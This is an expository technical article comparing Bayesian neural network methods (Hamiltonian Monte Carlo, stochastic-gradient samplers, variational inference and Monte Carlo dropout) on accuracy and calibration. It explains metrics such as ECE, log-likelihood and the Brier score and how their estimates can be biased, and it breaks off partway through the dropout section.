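# Accuracy and Calibration in Bayesian Deep Learning: How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Variational Inference, Monte Carlo Dropout and Deep Ensembles Compare

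## What accuracy and calibration measure in a Bayesian neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. A Bayesian neural network replaces the single trained setting of the weights with a probability distribution over all possible settings, and it predicts by averaging over that distribution. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. It is appealing because many settings can fit the training data about equally well yet give different answers on a new input, and the average reflects this uncertainty. Exact averaging is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it, chiefly with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout or deep ensembles. They then compare these methods on accuracy, which is how often the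 predictions are right, and calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the frequency of being right. The most accurate method is often not the best calibrated.

### The averaged prediction

A classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and outputs a probability for each of $K$ classes. Its last layer produces $K$ raw numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

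$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}.$$

Write $p(y\mid x,w)$ for the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to class $y$. After seeing training data $\mathcal{D}$, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights that the data support:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w).$$

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)$ is the probability that the network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights that the modeller fixes beforehand, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. A weight setting therefore scores high when it fits the labels and is also plausible under the prior. The prediction for a new input is the Bayesian model average,

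$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw .$$

No closed form exists for this integral when the model is a neural network, as Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, point out. The usual substitute is a finite average over $M$ weight settings drawn from the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y\mid x,w_m), \qquad w_m\sim p(w\mid\mathcal{D}).$$

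Suppose three sampled networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.99, 0.55 and 0.20. The Bayesian formula averages these probabilities, giving 0.58, which is much less confident than the first network alone. Averaging their logits instead and then converting to a probability gives 0.76 in a two-class problem. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging logits shifts both confidence and calibration.

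### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model assigns the true class the highest probability. A correct answer counts the same whether that probability is 0.51 or 0.99. Confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any class.

Calibration ties the two together. A classifier is perfectly calibrated, in the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, when

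$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p) = p \quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1],$$

where $\hat Y$ is the predicted class and $\hat P$ its confidence. Of a hundred predictions at 0.8, about eighty should be right. If only seventy are right the model is overconfident at that level, and if ninety are right it is underconfident. Their paper drew wide attention to the problem because a 110-layer image classifier turned out more accurate than a small network of 1990s design, while its average confidence ran well above its accuracy. The small network's confidence matched its accuracy closely.

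A reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. It groups test predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap between accuracy and confidence may come from only a few predictions.

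The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ (here $M$ counts bins),

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their mean confidence. Take 100 predictions at two confidence levels:

| Predictions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
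|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Mean confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.83 and accuracy is 0.79, a difference of only 0.04, because the model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, so the errors partly cancel. The formula prevents this cancellation between bins by taking the absolute value inside each bin before averaging.

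### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Two other measures use the whole list of class probabilities and need no bins. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

$$\mathrm{LL}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

For a Bayesian model average, $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the averaged probability, and the usual name is log pointwise predictive density (LPPD):

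$$\mathrm{LPPD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_i\mid x_i,w_m)\Bigr).$$

Higher is better. Many papers flip the sign and report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), for which lower is better. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probabilities and the outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{ik}-\mathbf 1[y_i=k]\bigr)^2,$$

and lower is better. Conventions differ. Some authors sum over test points where others average, and the multiclass formulas in Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, divide by the number of classes as well, so values from two papers may not share a scale.

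Both are proper scores: a forecaster who knows the true probability gets the best expected score by reporting exactly that. For the Brier score in a two-outcome problem the proof takes one line. If the event happens with probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. For the logarithm, setting the derivative of $q\log p+(1-q)\log(1-p)$ to zero gives $p=q$ again. *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, who wanted a rule that would encourage forecasters to be honest. In the example above, forecasting 0.95 for the first group when the true rate is 0.85 costs an expected squared error of 0.1375 instead of 0.1275.

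A proper score, such as log-likelihood, improves when a model separates the classes better and also when its probabilities match observed frequencies more closely. In theory, the score can be split into a refinement part and a calibration part, which measure these two qualities. A better log-likelihood alone therefore does not establish better calibration.

NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Giving the true class a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the summed NLL, about as much as 65 correct predictions at 0.9, and a probability of zero makes the NLL infinite. The Brier score of a single prediction never exceeds 2. A few bad errors can therefore determine a ranking by NLL while barely changing the Brier score. Lane considers NLL's sensitivity to single points a drawback, especially when some test labels are wrong.

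A higher log-likelihood on test data does not necessarily mean that a Bayesian method has come closer to the true posterior, though researchers often interpret it that way. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) gives counterexamples, some as simple as linear regression, in which the worse approximation gets the higher score. Most benchmarks measure only how well a method predicts, not how closely it approximates the posterior.

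### Regression

When the target is a number, such as a temperature or a distance, the counterpart of accuracy is the root mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2},$$

with $\hat y_i$ the mean prediction. RMSE ignores the predicted spread altogether. Log-likelihood carries over with a probability density in place of a class probability, and it can disagree with RMSE about which model is better, because a model with slightly worse means and a much more realistic spread can come out ahead.

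Interval coverage is the counterpart of calibration for predictions given as intervals. A Bayesian model can output a 90% interval for each test point, and coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true value. A model is overconfident if its 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time, and too cautious if they contain it 99% of the time. Coverage should be reported with the average interval width, since an interval from minus infinity to infinity always contains the true value. Among models that reach the stated coverage, the best has the narrowest intervals.

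The "true value" can be the observed outcome, which any test set includes, or the underlying quantity behind a noisy outcome, which is known only in a simulation. Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, used the underlying quantity. They generated 100 two-class datasets from a known distribution and checked whether each method's 90% intervals contained the true class probability. Networks fitted by Markov chain sampling, the family of methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, reached 91% coverage with an ECE of 0.04. Deep ensembles had a comparable ECE, but their coverage fell far below 90%. So a model's class probabilities can be right on average while its uncertainty about those probabilities is badly wrong, and ECE does not detect this. The networks had only two layers of ten units, which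 limits what the result implies for large ones.

### What goes wrong with ECE

ECE depends on how the bins are chosen. If the worked example above used two bins, split at 0.5, all 100 predictions would land in the upper one and the ECE would drop from 0.08 to 0.04, with no change in the model. Large bins let over- and underconfidence cancel, so with unlimited data a binned ECE never exceeds the true error. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined how rankings of models shift with the number and placement of bins, and concluded that ECE, the field's default metric, was a poor one.

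Small test sets usually make the measured calibration error too high. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions at confidence 0.8, the expected number right is 16, but chance will often give 14 or 18. Taking the absolute value turns every such deviation into a positive gap between accuracy and confidence. The average gap is about 0.07 with 20 predictions and about 0.007 with 2,000. Using more bins on a fixed test set usually increases this spurious error because each bin holds fewer predictions.

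Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used a simulation to show how large the bias in ECE can be. They built an artificial, perfectly calibrated model whose confidences followed those of a real image classifier. They then drew a million test sets of 200 points each and computed the usual ECE with 15 equal-width bins, which was repeatedly large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because people most want to tell good methods apart.

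*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives a formula for the expected value of the squared version of ECE. For a perfectly calibrated two-class model with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about $K/(6n)$, where $K$ is now the number of bins and $n$ the number of test points. With 15 bins and 200 points, this is 0.0125, whose square root is 0.11. With 10,000 points, the square root is still 0.016. The effect is smaller for real image classifiers because most of their confidences are near 1, where outcomes vary less.

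That last point affects comparisons between Bayesian methods. The noise in one outcome is about four times as large at confidence 0.8 as at 0.99. An averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is usually less confident. Two methods with the same true calibration can therefore get different ECEs on the same test set because one tends to give lower confidences. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes, for models in general, that the overestimate may differ from one model to another. Subtracting one ECE from another therefore may not remove it.

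ECE also measures calibration only for the predicted class. Lane calls this confidence calibration and distinguishes it from class-wise calibration, where the probabilities for each class separately must match frequencies, and from full multiclass calibration, where the probabilities for all classes must be right jointly. For example, suppose a diagnostic model outputs 0.7 for "benign", 0.2 for "infection" and 0.1 for "cancer" on a group of patients of whom 70% have a benign condition, 5% an infection and 25% cancer. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the chance of cancer by more than half. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes the static calibration error, which repeats the binned calculation for every class and averages the results.

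ECE is not a proper score. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 on every input has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 10%. A low ECE is therefore informative only alongside accuracy or a proper score. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a very high ECE is useful by itself, because it indicates that something is wrong with the probabilities.

### Current advice on measuring calibration

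Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that no estimator of calibration error is accurate for every data distribution. However large the test set, some distribution makes the estimator's average error on the squared calibration error at least $c(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is a probability inside the model's output range. At $c=0.5$ this bound is 0.125. The theorem holds because accuracy could vary with confidence too rapidly for any finite sample to detect. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) shows a related result, that a low ECE can be certified from data only for models whose output is piecewise constant, which excludes even ordinary logistic regression. It recommends the cutoff calibration error, which compares outcomes and predictions over intervals of predicted probability and can be certified with a finite test set.

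Under mild assumptions, better estimates of calibration error are possible, and the simplest still use bins. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions than with bins of equal width. For well-calibrated models, they found that a debiased estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin, did best. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises the bias. This number grows with the cube root of the test set size, so a test set eight times as large needs only twice as many bins.

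Chatterjee and Barber drop the bins. Their rankECE sorts the test points by predicted probability and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_{i}-Z_{i})(Y_{i+1}-Z_{i+1}),$$

where $Z_i$ is the $i$-th smallest predicted probability and $Y_i$ is 1 or 0 according to the outcome. Neighbours have almost the same prediction but independent noise, so for a calibrated model the products average to zero, whereas a binned estimate squares a noisy average and keeps the noise. In simulations and on four sentiment classifiers it followed the reference value more closely than binned estimates did. The method as they present it handles two classes and the squared error, so a multiclass comparison would have to reduce its predictions to right or wrong first.

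*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead measures calibration error by how much the best possible recalibration would improve the model's predictions. The method splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration function on four, and measures how much the function lowers a suitable loss on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. An imperfect recalibration function recovers only some of the possible improvement, so the estimate is on average a lower bound on the true error. Berta, Braun and colleagues tested the method on 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers, with labels redrawn from a fitted model so that the true error was known. For binary ECE, most older estimators fitted to the evaluation points were too high in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the V-ECE variants. In the multiclass tests, V-ECE was the most accurate of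 five estimators.

V-ECE tends to underestimate calibration error. Its median value was 84% of the true absolute error in the binary case and about 72% in the multiclass case, but only 37% and 30% for the squared versions. The older estimators were also better at ranking eight binary classifiers by absolute calibration error. There is still no dependable way to tell which of several nearly calibrated methods is best calibrated.

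The advice to rank by proper scores comes from *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments on methods that adjust a finished classifier's probabilities. *CalArena* ranks methods by the improvement in Brier score and keeps ECE as a diagnostic. Methods that sort predictions into bins did well on binned ECE but worsened the Brier score. This ranking works because adjusting a frozen classifier's outputs cannot make it better at telling classes apart, so any gain in Brier score must come from calibration. A deep ensemble and a variational network are different classifiers, so a lower Brier score may come from better calibration or from better separation of the classes. Comparisons of Bayesian methods therefore need accuracy, a proper score and a calibration estimate together. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise recommend several metrics, and matched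 computing budgets where possible, since an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to train as one.

### Ranking disagreement and trade-off

Suppose method A reaches 92% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03, and method B reaches 91% with an ECE of 0.01, so the more accurate method is less well calibrated. These results don't show that A's higher accuracy worsened its calibration, because the two methods may also differ in the number of networks, the prior, the training schedule and the computing budget, and any of these could affect accuracy or calibration without affecting the other. The gap in ECE might also be largely estimation bias. Or A's probabilities might be too extreme throughout, in which case temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number, could correct them without changing any predicted class.

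A trade-off between accuracy and calibration is a stronger claim. It means that changing one setting, with everything else held fixed, improves one and worsens the other. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving well past the penalty that gave the best accuracy. A stronger penalty therefore improved both measures up to that point, and beyond it improved calibration but reduced accuracy. A setting can produce a trade-off over only part of its range, which a table with one row per method cannot show.

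## How the four methods work

All four methods make predictions by averaging the class probabilities from several settings of a network's weights. Suppose three settings give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25 that a photograph shows a cat, which average to 0.70. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws the three settings from a simulation of the posterior. Variational inference (VI) draws them from a Gaussian fitted to the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and deletes a different random subset of its units for each setting. A deep ensemble trains three networks from different random starts. The methods also differ in how much computation they need to find the settings and in which settings they tend to miss.

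### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC is a Markov chain sampler. Such samplers build a long sequence of weight settings, each a modification of the last, so that in the long run the sequence visits every region in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version shifts the weights by a small random amount and then decides whether to keep the change, but this random wandering is very slow when there are thousands of weights. HMC replaces it with directed motion. Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth published HMC in 1987 for simulations in particle physics, and Neal (2011) recounts in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* that its statistical applications began with his use of it for neural networks.

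The method treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle on a surface whose height, the potential energy, is the negative log posterior up to a constant:

$$U(w) = -\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)-\log p(w).$$

Probable weights lie in the valleys. Each weight also gets a momentum, an auxiliary number with no meaning for the network. With $r$ for the list of momenta, the total energy is $H(w,r)=U(w)+\tfrac12\lVert r\rVert^2$, and the particle moves by

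$$\frac{dw}{dt}=r,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-\nabla U(w).$$

Neal compares this to a puck that slides without friction over a surface of varying height. One iteration has four steps:

1. Draw a fresh momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Follow the motion for $L$ small steps of size $\varepsilon$, which gives a proposal $(w^*,r^*)$.
3. Accept the proposal with probability $\min\bigl(1,\,e^{H(w,r)-H(w^*,r^*)}\bigr)$.
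4. Record the new weights after an acceptance, or the old weights a second time after a rejection.

A computer cannot follow the motion exactly, so step 2 uses the leapfrog scheme, which moves the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half:

$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\varepsilon r,\qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

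The chain samples the joint distribution proportional to $e^{-H(w,r)}$, which is the posterior multiplied by an independent Gaussian for the momenta, so ignoring the momenta leaves draws from the posterior. Exact motion keeps $H$ constant, so an exact simulation would accept every proposal, however far it had travelled. The leapfrog scheme lets $H$ drift a little, which step 3 corrects for. In an example of Neal's with two correlated variables, the energy is 0.41 too high after 25 leapfrog steps, and the acceptance probability is $e^{-0.41}=0.66$. Without the fresh momenta in step 1, the total energy would stay nearly fixed, and the particle could never climb to a height above its initial energy.

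The step size has to be small enough for the narrowest direction of the posterior, while the trajectory has to be long enough to cross the widest. In Neal's example, the variables each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the simulation becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.45. The limit is far smaller in a real network. Izmailov and colleagues tested a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised the step size from $10^{-5}$ to $5\cdot10^{-4}$, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%.

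For the trajectory length they propose

$$\tau=\frac{\pi\,\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. The rule comes from a case with an exact solution. If the target is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, each weight swings like a pendulum, and after time $t$ its value is $w\cos(t/\alpha)+\alpha r\sin(t/\alpha)$. At $t=\pi\alpha/2$ the cosine is zero and the sine is one, so the new value is $\alpha r$. This is a perfect draw from the target and owes nothing to the starting point. A neural network posterior is not Gaussian, but Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights spread about as widely under the posterior as under the prior, so the prior's scale is a sensible guide.

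HMC needs so much computation because each trajectory has many steps. With a prior variance of 1/5, the rule gives a $\tau$ of about 0.70, so at a step size of $10^{-5}$ one trajectory takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. Each step needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes about as much computation as one epoch (one pass over the training data) of ordinary training. Three chains of 290 iterations therefore take the equivalent of more than 60 million epochs. Izmailov and colleagues spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips, which needed about an hour for each sample.

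Such trajectories take too much computation for most users. Mohan and Scaife (2024), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for radio galaxy classification*, ran HMC on a network of 232,444 weights with 584 training images. They took 50 leapfrog steps of size $10^{-4}$, which gives a trajectory length of 0.005, while the rule would give 0.157 for their prior. Successive samples from short trajectories are nearly identical, so they kept only one sample in every thousand. The run still took 170 hours on two GPUs. The no-U-turn sampler, a common variant of HMC, picks the number of steps automatically by stopping when the path starts to turn back.

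No test can prove that a chain has converged, because it may have missed a region that holds most of the probability. The usual check runs several chains from different starts and computes $\hat R$, which compares the spread of the pooled samples with the average spread within a chain. If one chain keeps giving an image a cat probability near 0.9 and another keeps giving it 0.3, the pooled spread is much larger than the spread within each chain, and $\hat R$ is well above 1. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Izmailov and colleagues, 91% of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. $\hat R$ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains had settled in different parts of weight space but mostly agreed on predictions. This can happen because many weight settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but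 not the outputs.

Even with long trajectories, HMC explores the high-probability region it is in far better than it moves to another, which is why *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) classes it as a local sampler. HMC is guaranteed to be exact only if it runs infinitely long, and a finite chain may miss another such region entirely.

### Small-batch relatives of HMC

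Ordinary training avoids full passes over the data by estimating the gradient from a small random batch. With $N$ training examples and a batch $B$ of $n$, the estimate is

$$\nabla\tilde U(w)=-\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\nabla\log p(w).$$

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) turns this into a sampler by adding Gaussian noise to every update:

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla\tilde U(w)+\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\varepsilon).$$

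Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, explain why estimating the gradient from a batch does little harm when the step size $\varepsilon$ is small. The injected noise has variance $\varepsilon$, while the noise from using a batch has variance proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the step size tenfold therefore cuts the first variance tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so the injected noise dominates at small step sizes. They also drop the accept step, which would need the whole dataset, because the rejection rate goes to zero with the step size.

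The argument requires steps that shrink towards zero, which makes the chain explore more and more slowly. In practice many users stop shrinking the step and accept some bias. Izmailov and colleagues, for instance, kept it constant for 10,000 epochs per chain. Welling and Teh also acknowledge that their method has limits. It moves by a random walk, and they estimate that it needs on the order of $N/n$ steps, a full pass over the data, to cross the posterior once.

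Putting the small-batch gradient into HMC itself turns out to be harder. Chen, Fox and Guestrin (2014), in *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, proved that the obvious substitution breaks the method. In terms of the puck, the noise acts like a random wind that keeps adding energy, and the distribution of positions spreads out towards a uniform one. Their remedy, known as SGHMC, is friction, which removes energy at the rate at which the noise supplies it:

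$$\Delta w=v,\qquad \Delta v=-\eta\,\nabla\tilde U(w)-a\,v+\mathcal N\bigl(0,\,2(a-\hat b)\eta\bigr).$$

Here $v$ is a rescaled momentum, $\eta$ is now a learning rate, $a$ is the friction and $\hat b$ is an estimate of the batch noise, which users can set to zero. Without the noise term this is ordinary gradient descent with momentum $1-a$, so existing training code needs little change. At $a=1$ the old momentum drops out and the update becomes SGLD, a special case also noted in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024). Chen and colleagues tested the samplers on a one-dimensional distribution with two peaks. The naive version missed the target badly unless they restored the accept step, while the version with friction came close to the target without that step.

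The balance is exact only if the user knows the batch noise or lets the step size go to zero. Izmailov and colleagues call the family fundamentally biased because of the missing accept step and the batch noise.

### Variational inference

VI replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb E_q[\log q-\log p]$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Nobody can compute the divergence from the posterior directly, because it contains the unknown constant $p(\mathcal D)$. But Bayes' rule gives

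$$\log p(\mathcal D)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{q}\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\bigr).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The first term of the ELBO is higher when $q$ favours weights that fit the data, and the second lowers the ELBO as $q$ moves away from the prior.

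The usual family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which each weight has its own mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and is independent of all the others. With a zero-mean Gaussian prior of standard deviation $\alpha$, the penalty has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)=\sum_i\Bigl[\log\frac{\alpha}{\sigma_i}+\frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2\alpha^2}-\frac12\Bigr].$$

The $\mu_i^2$ part is ordinary weight decay, and the logarithm penalizes precision. With $\alpha=1$, a weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a total penalty of 1.93. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 adds another 2.3, so a weight becomes more precise only if the better fit to the data outweighs the added penalty.

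Variational inference (VI) trains a network much as usual, except that each weight has two learnable numbers, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, instead of one. At each step the algorithm draws a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon_i$ for each weight, sets $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i$, computes the loss on a small batch, and adjusts $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ by gradient descent. Writing the weight this way lets the gradient pass through the random draw. Gillis and Trappenberg credit the practical schemes to Graves in 2011 and to Blundell and colleagues in 2015, whose version is called Bayes by Backprop. At test time the user draws perhaps 50 weight settings from $q$ and averages the predictions. Mohan and Scaife needed 40 minutes on one GPU for VI, about one five-hundredth of the GPU time of their HMC run.

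VI also yields an estimate of $\log p(\mathcal D)$, which a modeller can use to choose the prior. The choice of variational family limits the accuracy of this estimate. In a Bayesian linear regression example from Ober (2022), *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, the true prior standard deviation is 0.155. Optimising the bound with a full-covariance Gaussian recovers this value, while a mean-field Gaussian gives 0.092.

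### What a mean-field Gaussian cannot represent

Because it treats weights as independent, mean-field VI can understate or overstate uncertainty, depending on which combination of weights a prediction uses. Suppose the true posterior for two weights is a Gaussian in which each has standard deviation 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The closest mean-field Gaussian, in the sense of the KL divergence above, gives each weight a variance of $1-0.95^2=0.0975$, or a standard deviation of 0.31. If a prediction depends on the sum of the two weights, the true standard deviation of that sum is 1.97 but the approximation gives 0.44, which greatly understates the uncertainty. If the prediction depends on their difference, the true value is 0.32 and the approximation still gives 0.44, which overstates it.

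VI also tends to fit only one mode, or peak, of the posterior. If the posterior has two equal and well-separated peaks, a $q$ that matches one of them exactly has a KL divergence of only $\log 2\approx0.69$. A single Gaussian stretched across both would have a much higher KL divergence, because most of its mass would lie in the low-probability region between them. In the cat example, suppose the networks that output 0.95 and 0.90 are in one peak and the network that outputs 0.25 is in another. VI centred on the first peak never samples the third network, so its confidence is about 0.93 instead of 0.70. Missing a peak does no harm if it differs from the fitted one only by a swap of hidden units, because the two give identical predictions.

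Foong, Burt, Li and Turner (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit on mean-field networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output $\max(0,x)$. The limit holds however well the optimisation goes. If two clusters of training data lie on opposite sides of the origin, then at any point on the line between them that is nearer the origin than both, the variance of the network's output cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two clusters. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it is at most 0.14 in the gap, where the exact posterior can be much less certain. The theorem does not apply to networks with two or more hidden layers, because with enough units a mean-field Gaussian can approximate any mean and variance. In the paper's experiments, though, VI on deeper networks often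 still failed to widen the uncertainty in the gap.

In very wide networks, the best mean-field Gaussian can ignore the data. Coker and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Sheinkman and Wade (2025) in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, showed that its predictions approach those of the prior as the number of hidden units grows, if the activation function (the nonlinear function inside each unit) is odd apart from a constant offset. This condition holds for the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent but not for ReLU. The true posterior of the same wide network does respond to the data.

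The failure follows from the ELBO. The prior is a possible choice of $q$ with a penalty of zero, so the penalty for the best $q$ cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior. In a regression with fixed noise, that improvement has an upper limit that does not grow with the width. As the network widens, the limited penalty is spread over more weights, so the distribution of each weight stays almost identical to its prior. A hyperbolic tangent unit has an average output of zero under the prior, so the network's mean prediction changes only if the weights into and out of a unit both shift. Each shift is tiny, and under the usual scaling of weights, the sum of their products approaches zero as the layer widens. A ReLU unit has a positive average output, so shifts in the outgoing weights alone can change the mean prediction.

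Sheinkman and Wade saw this collapse when fitting 500 noisy points from a one-dimensional curve. Their mean-field sigmoid network failed to follow the data at 1,000 and 2,000 hidden units, while HMC did not fail in this way and the mean-field ReLU network remained usable. Allowing correlations between all the weights would remove the mean-field restriction, but they estimate that this takes at least a hundred times as long as HMC for wide networks.

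Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argued that depth makes up for the simple approximation. Consider two linear layers, with an outgoing weight $a$ and two incoming weights $c$ and $d$, all independent. The network as a whole multiplies its inputs by $ac$ and $ad$, and these products are correlated because they share $a$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(ac,ad)=\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathbb E[c]\,\mathbb E[d].$$

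So a deep network with independent weights can behave like a shallow one with correlated weights. Sheinkman and Wade found some support for this. When they increased the depth from one layer to six, with 20 units in each, the error and interval coverage of their mean-field ReLU network improved overall, although the sigmoid version got drastically worse at five layers. The argument shows that a good mean-field solution can exist in a deep network, but not that maximising the ELBO will find one, and the experiments of Foong and colleagues suggest that it often does not.

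HMC is not a reliable reference in such small studies either. Sheinkman and Wade found that their HMC intervals for the underlying curve were too narrow, more so than the VI intervals, and they suspect that the chains explored the posterior poorly.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that deletes each unit in a layer with some probability $p$, making a new random choice at every training step, and scales up the remaining units to compensate. It discourages overfitting. Users normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. For each test input, the user draws a random mask, which determines the units to delete, and runs the network. The user repeats this up to a few hundred times with new masks and averages the probabilities. In the cat example, one mask gives 0.95, another 0.90, and a third, which deletes units that matter for this photograph,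 gives 0.25. Training takes about as much computation as for one ordinary network, and any network trained with dropout can use the method without retraining.

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) interprets ordinary dropout training as variational inference. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting all of its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout defines a distribution $q$ over weights in which each group of outgoing weights is either at its trained value $\theta$ or at zero. Training with random masks estimates the first term of the ELBO, and weight decay acts as the KL penalty.

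In *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) objected to the derivation. Under $q$ a weight is exactly zero with probability $p$, but under a posterior with a smooth density any exact value has probability zero. The KL divergence between $q$ and such a posterior is therefore infinite for every $\theta$, so it cannot identify the best one. Gal and Ghahramani reached a finite objective by replacing the exact values with very narrow Gaussians and omitting a term that does not depend on $\theta$ but grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow.

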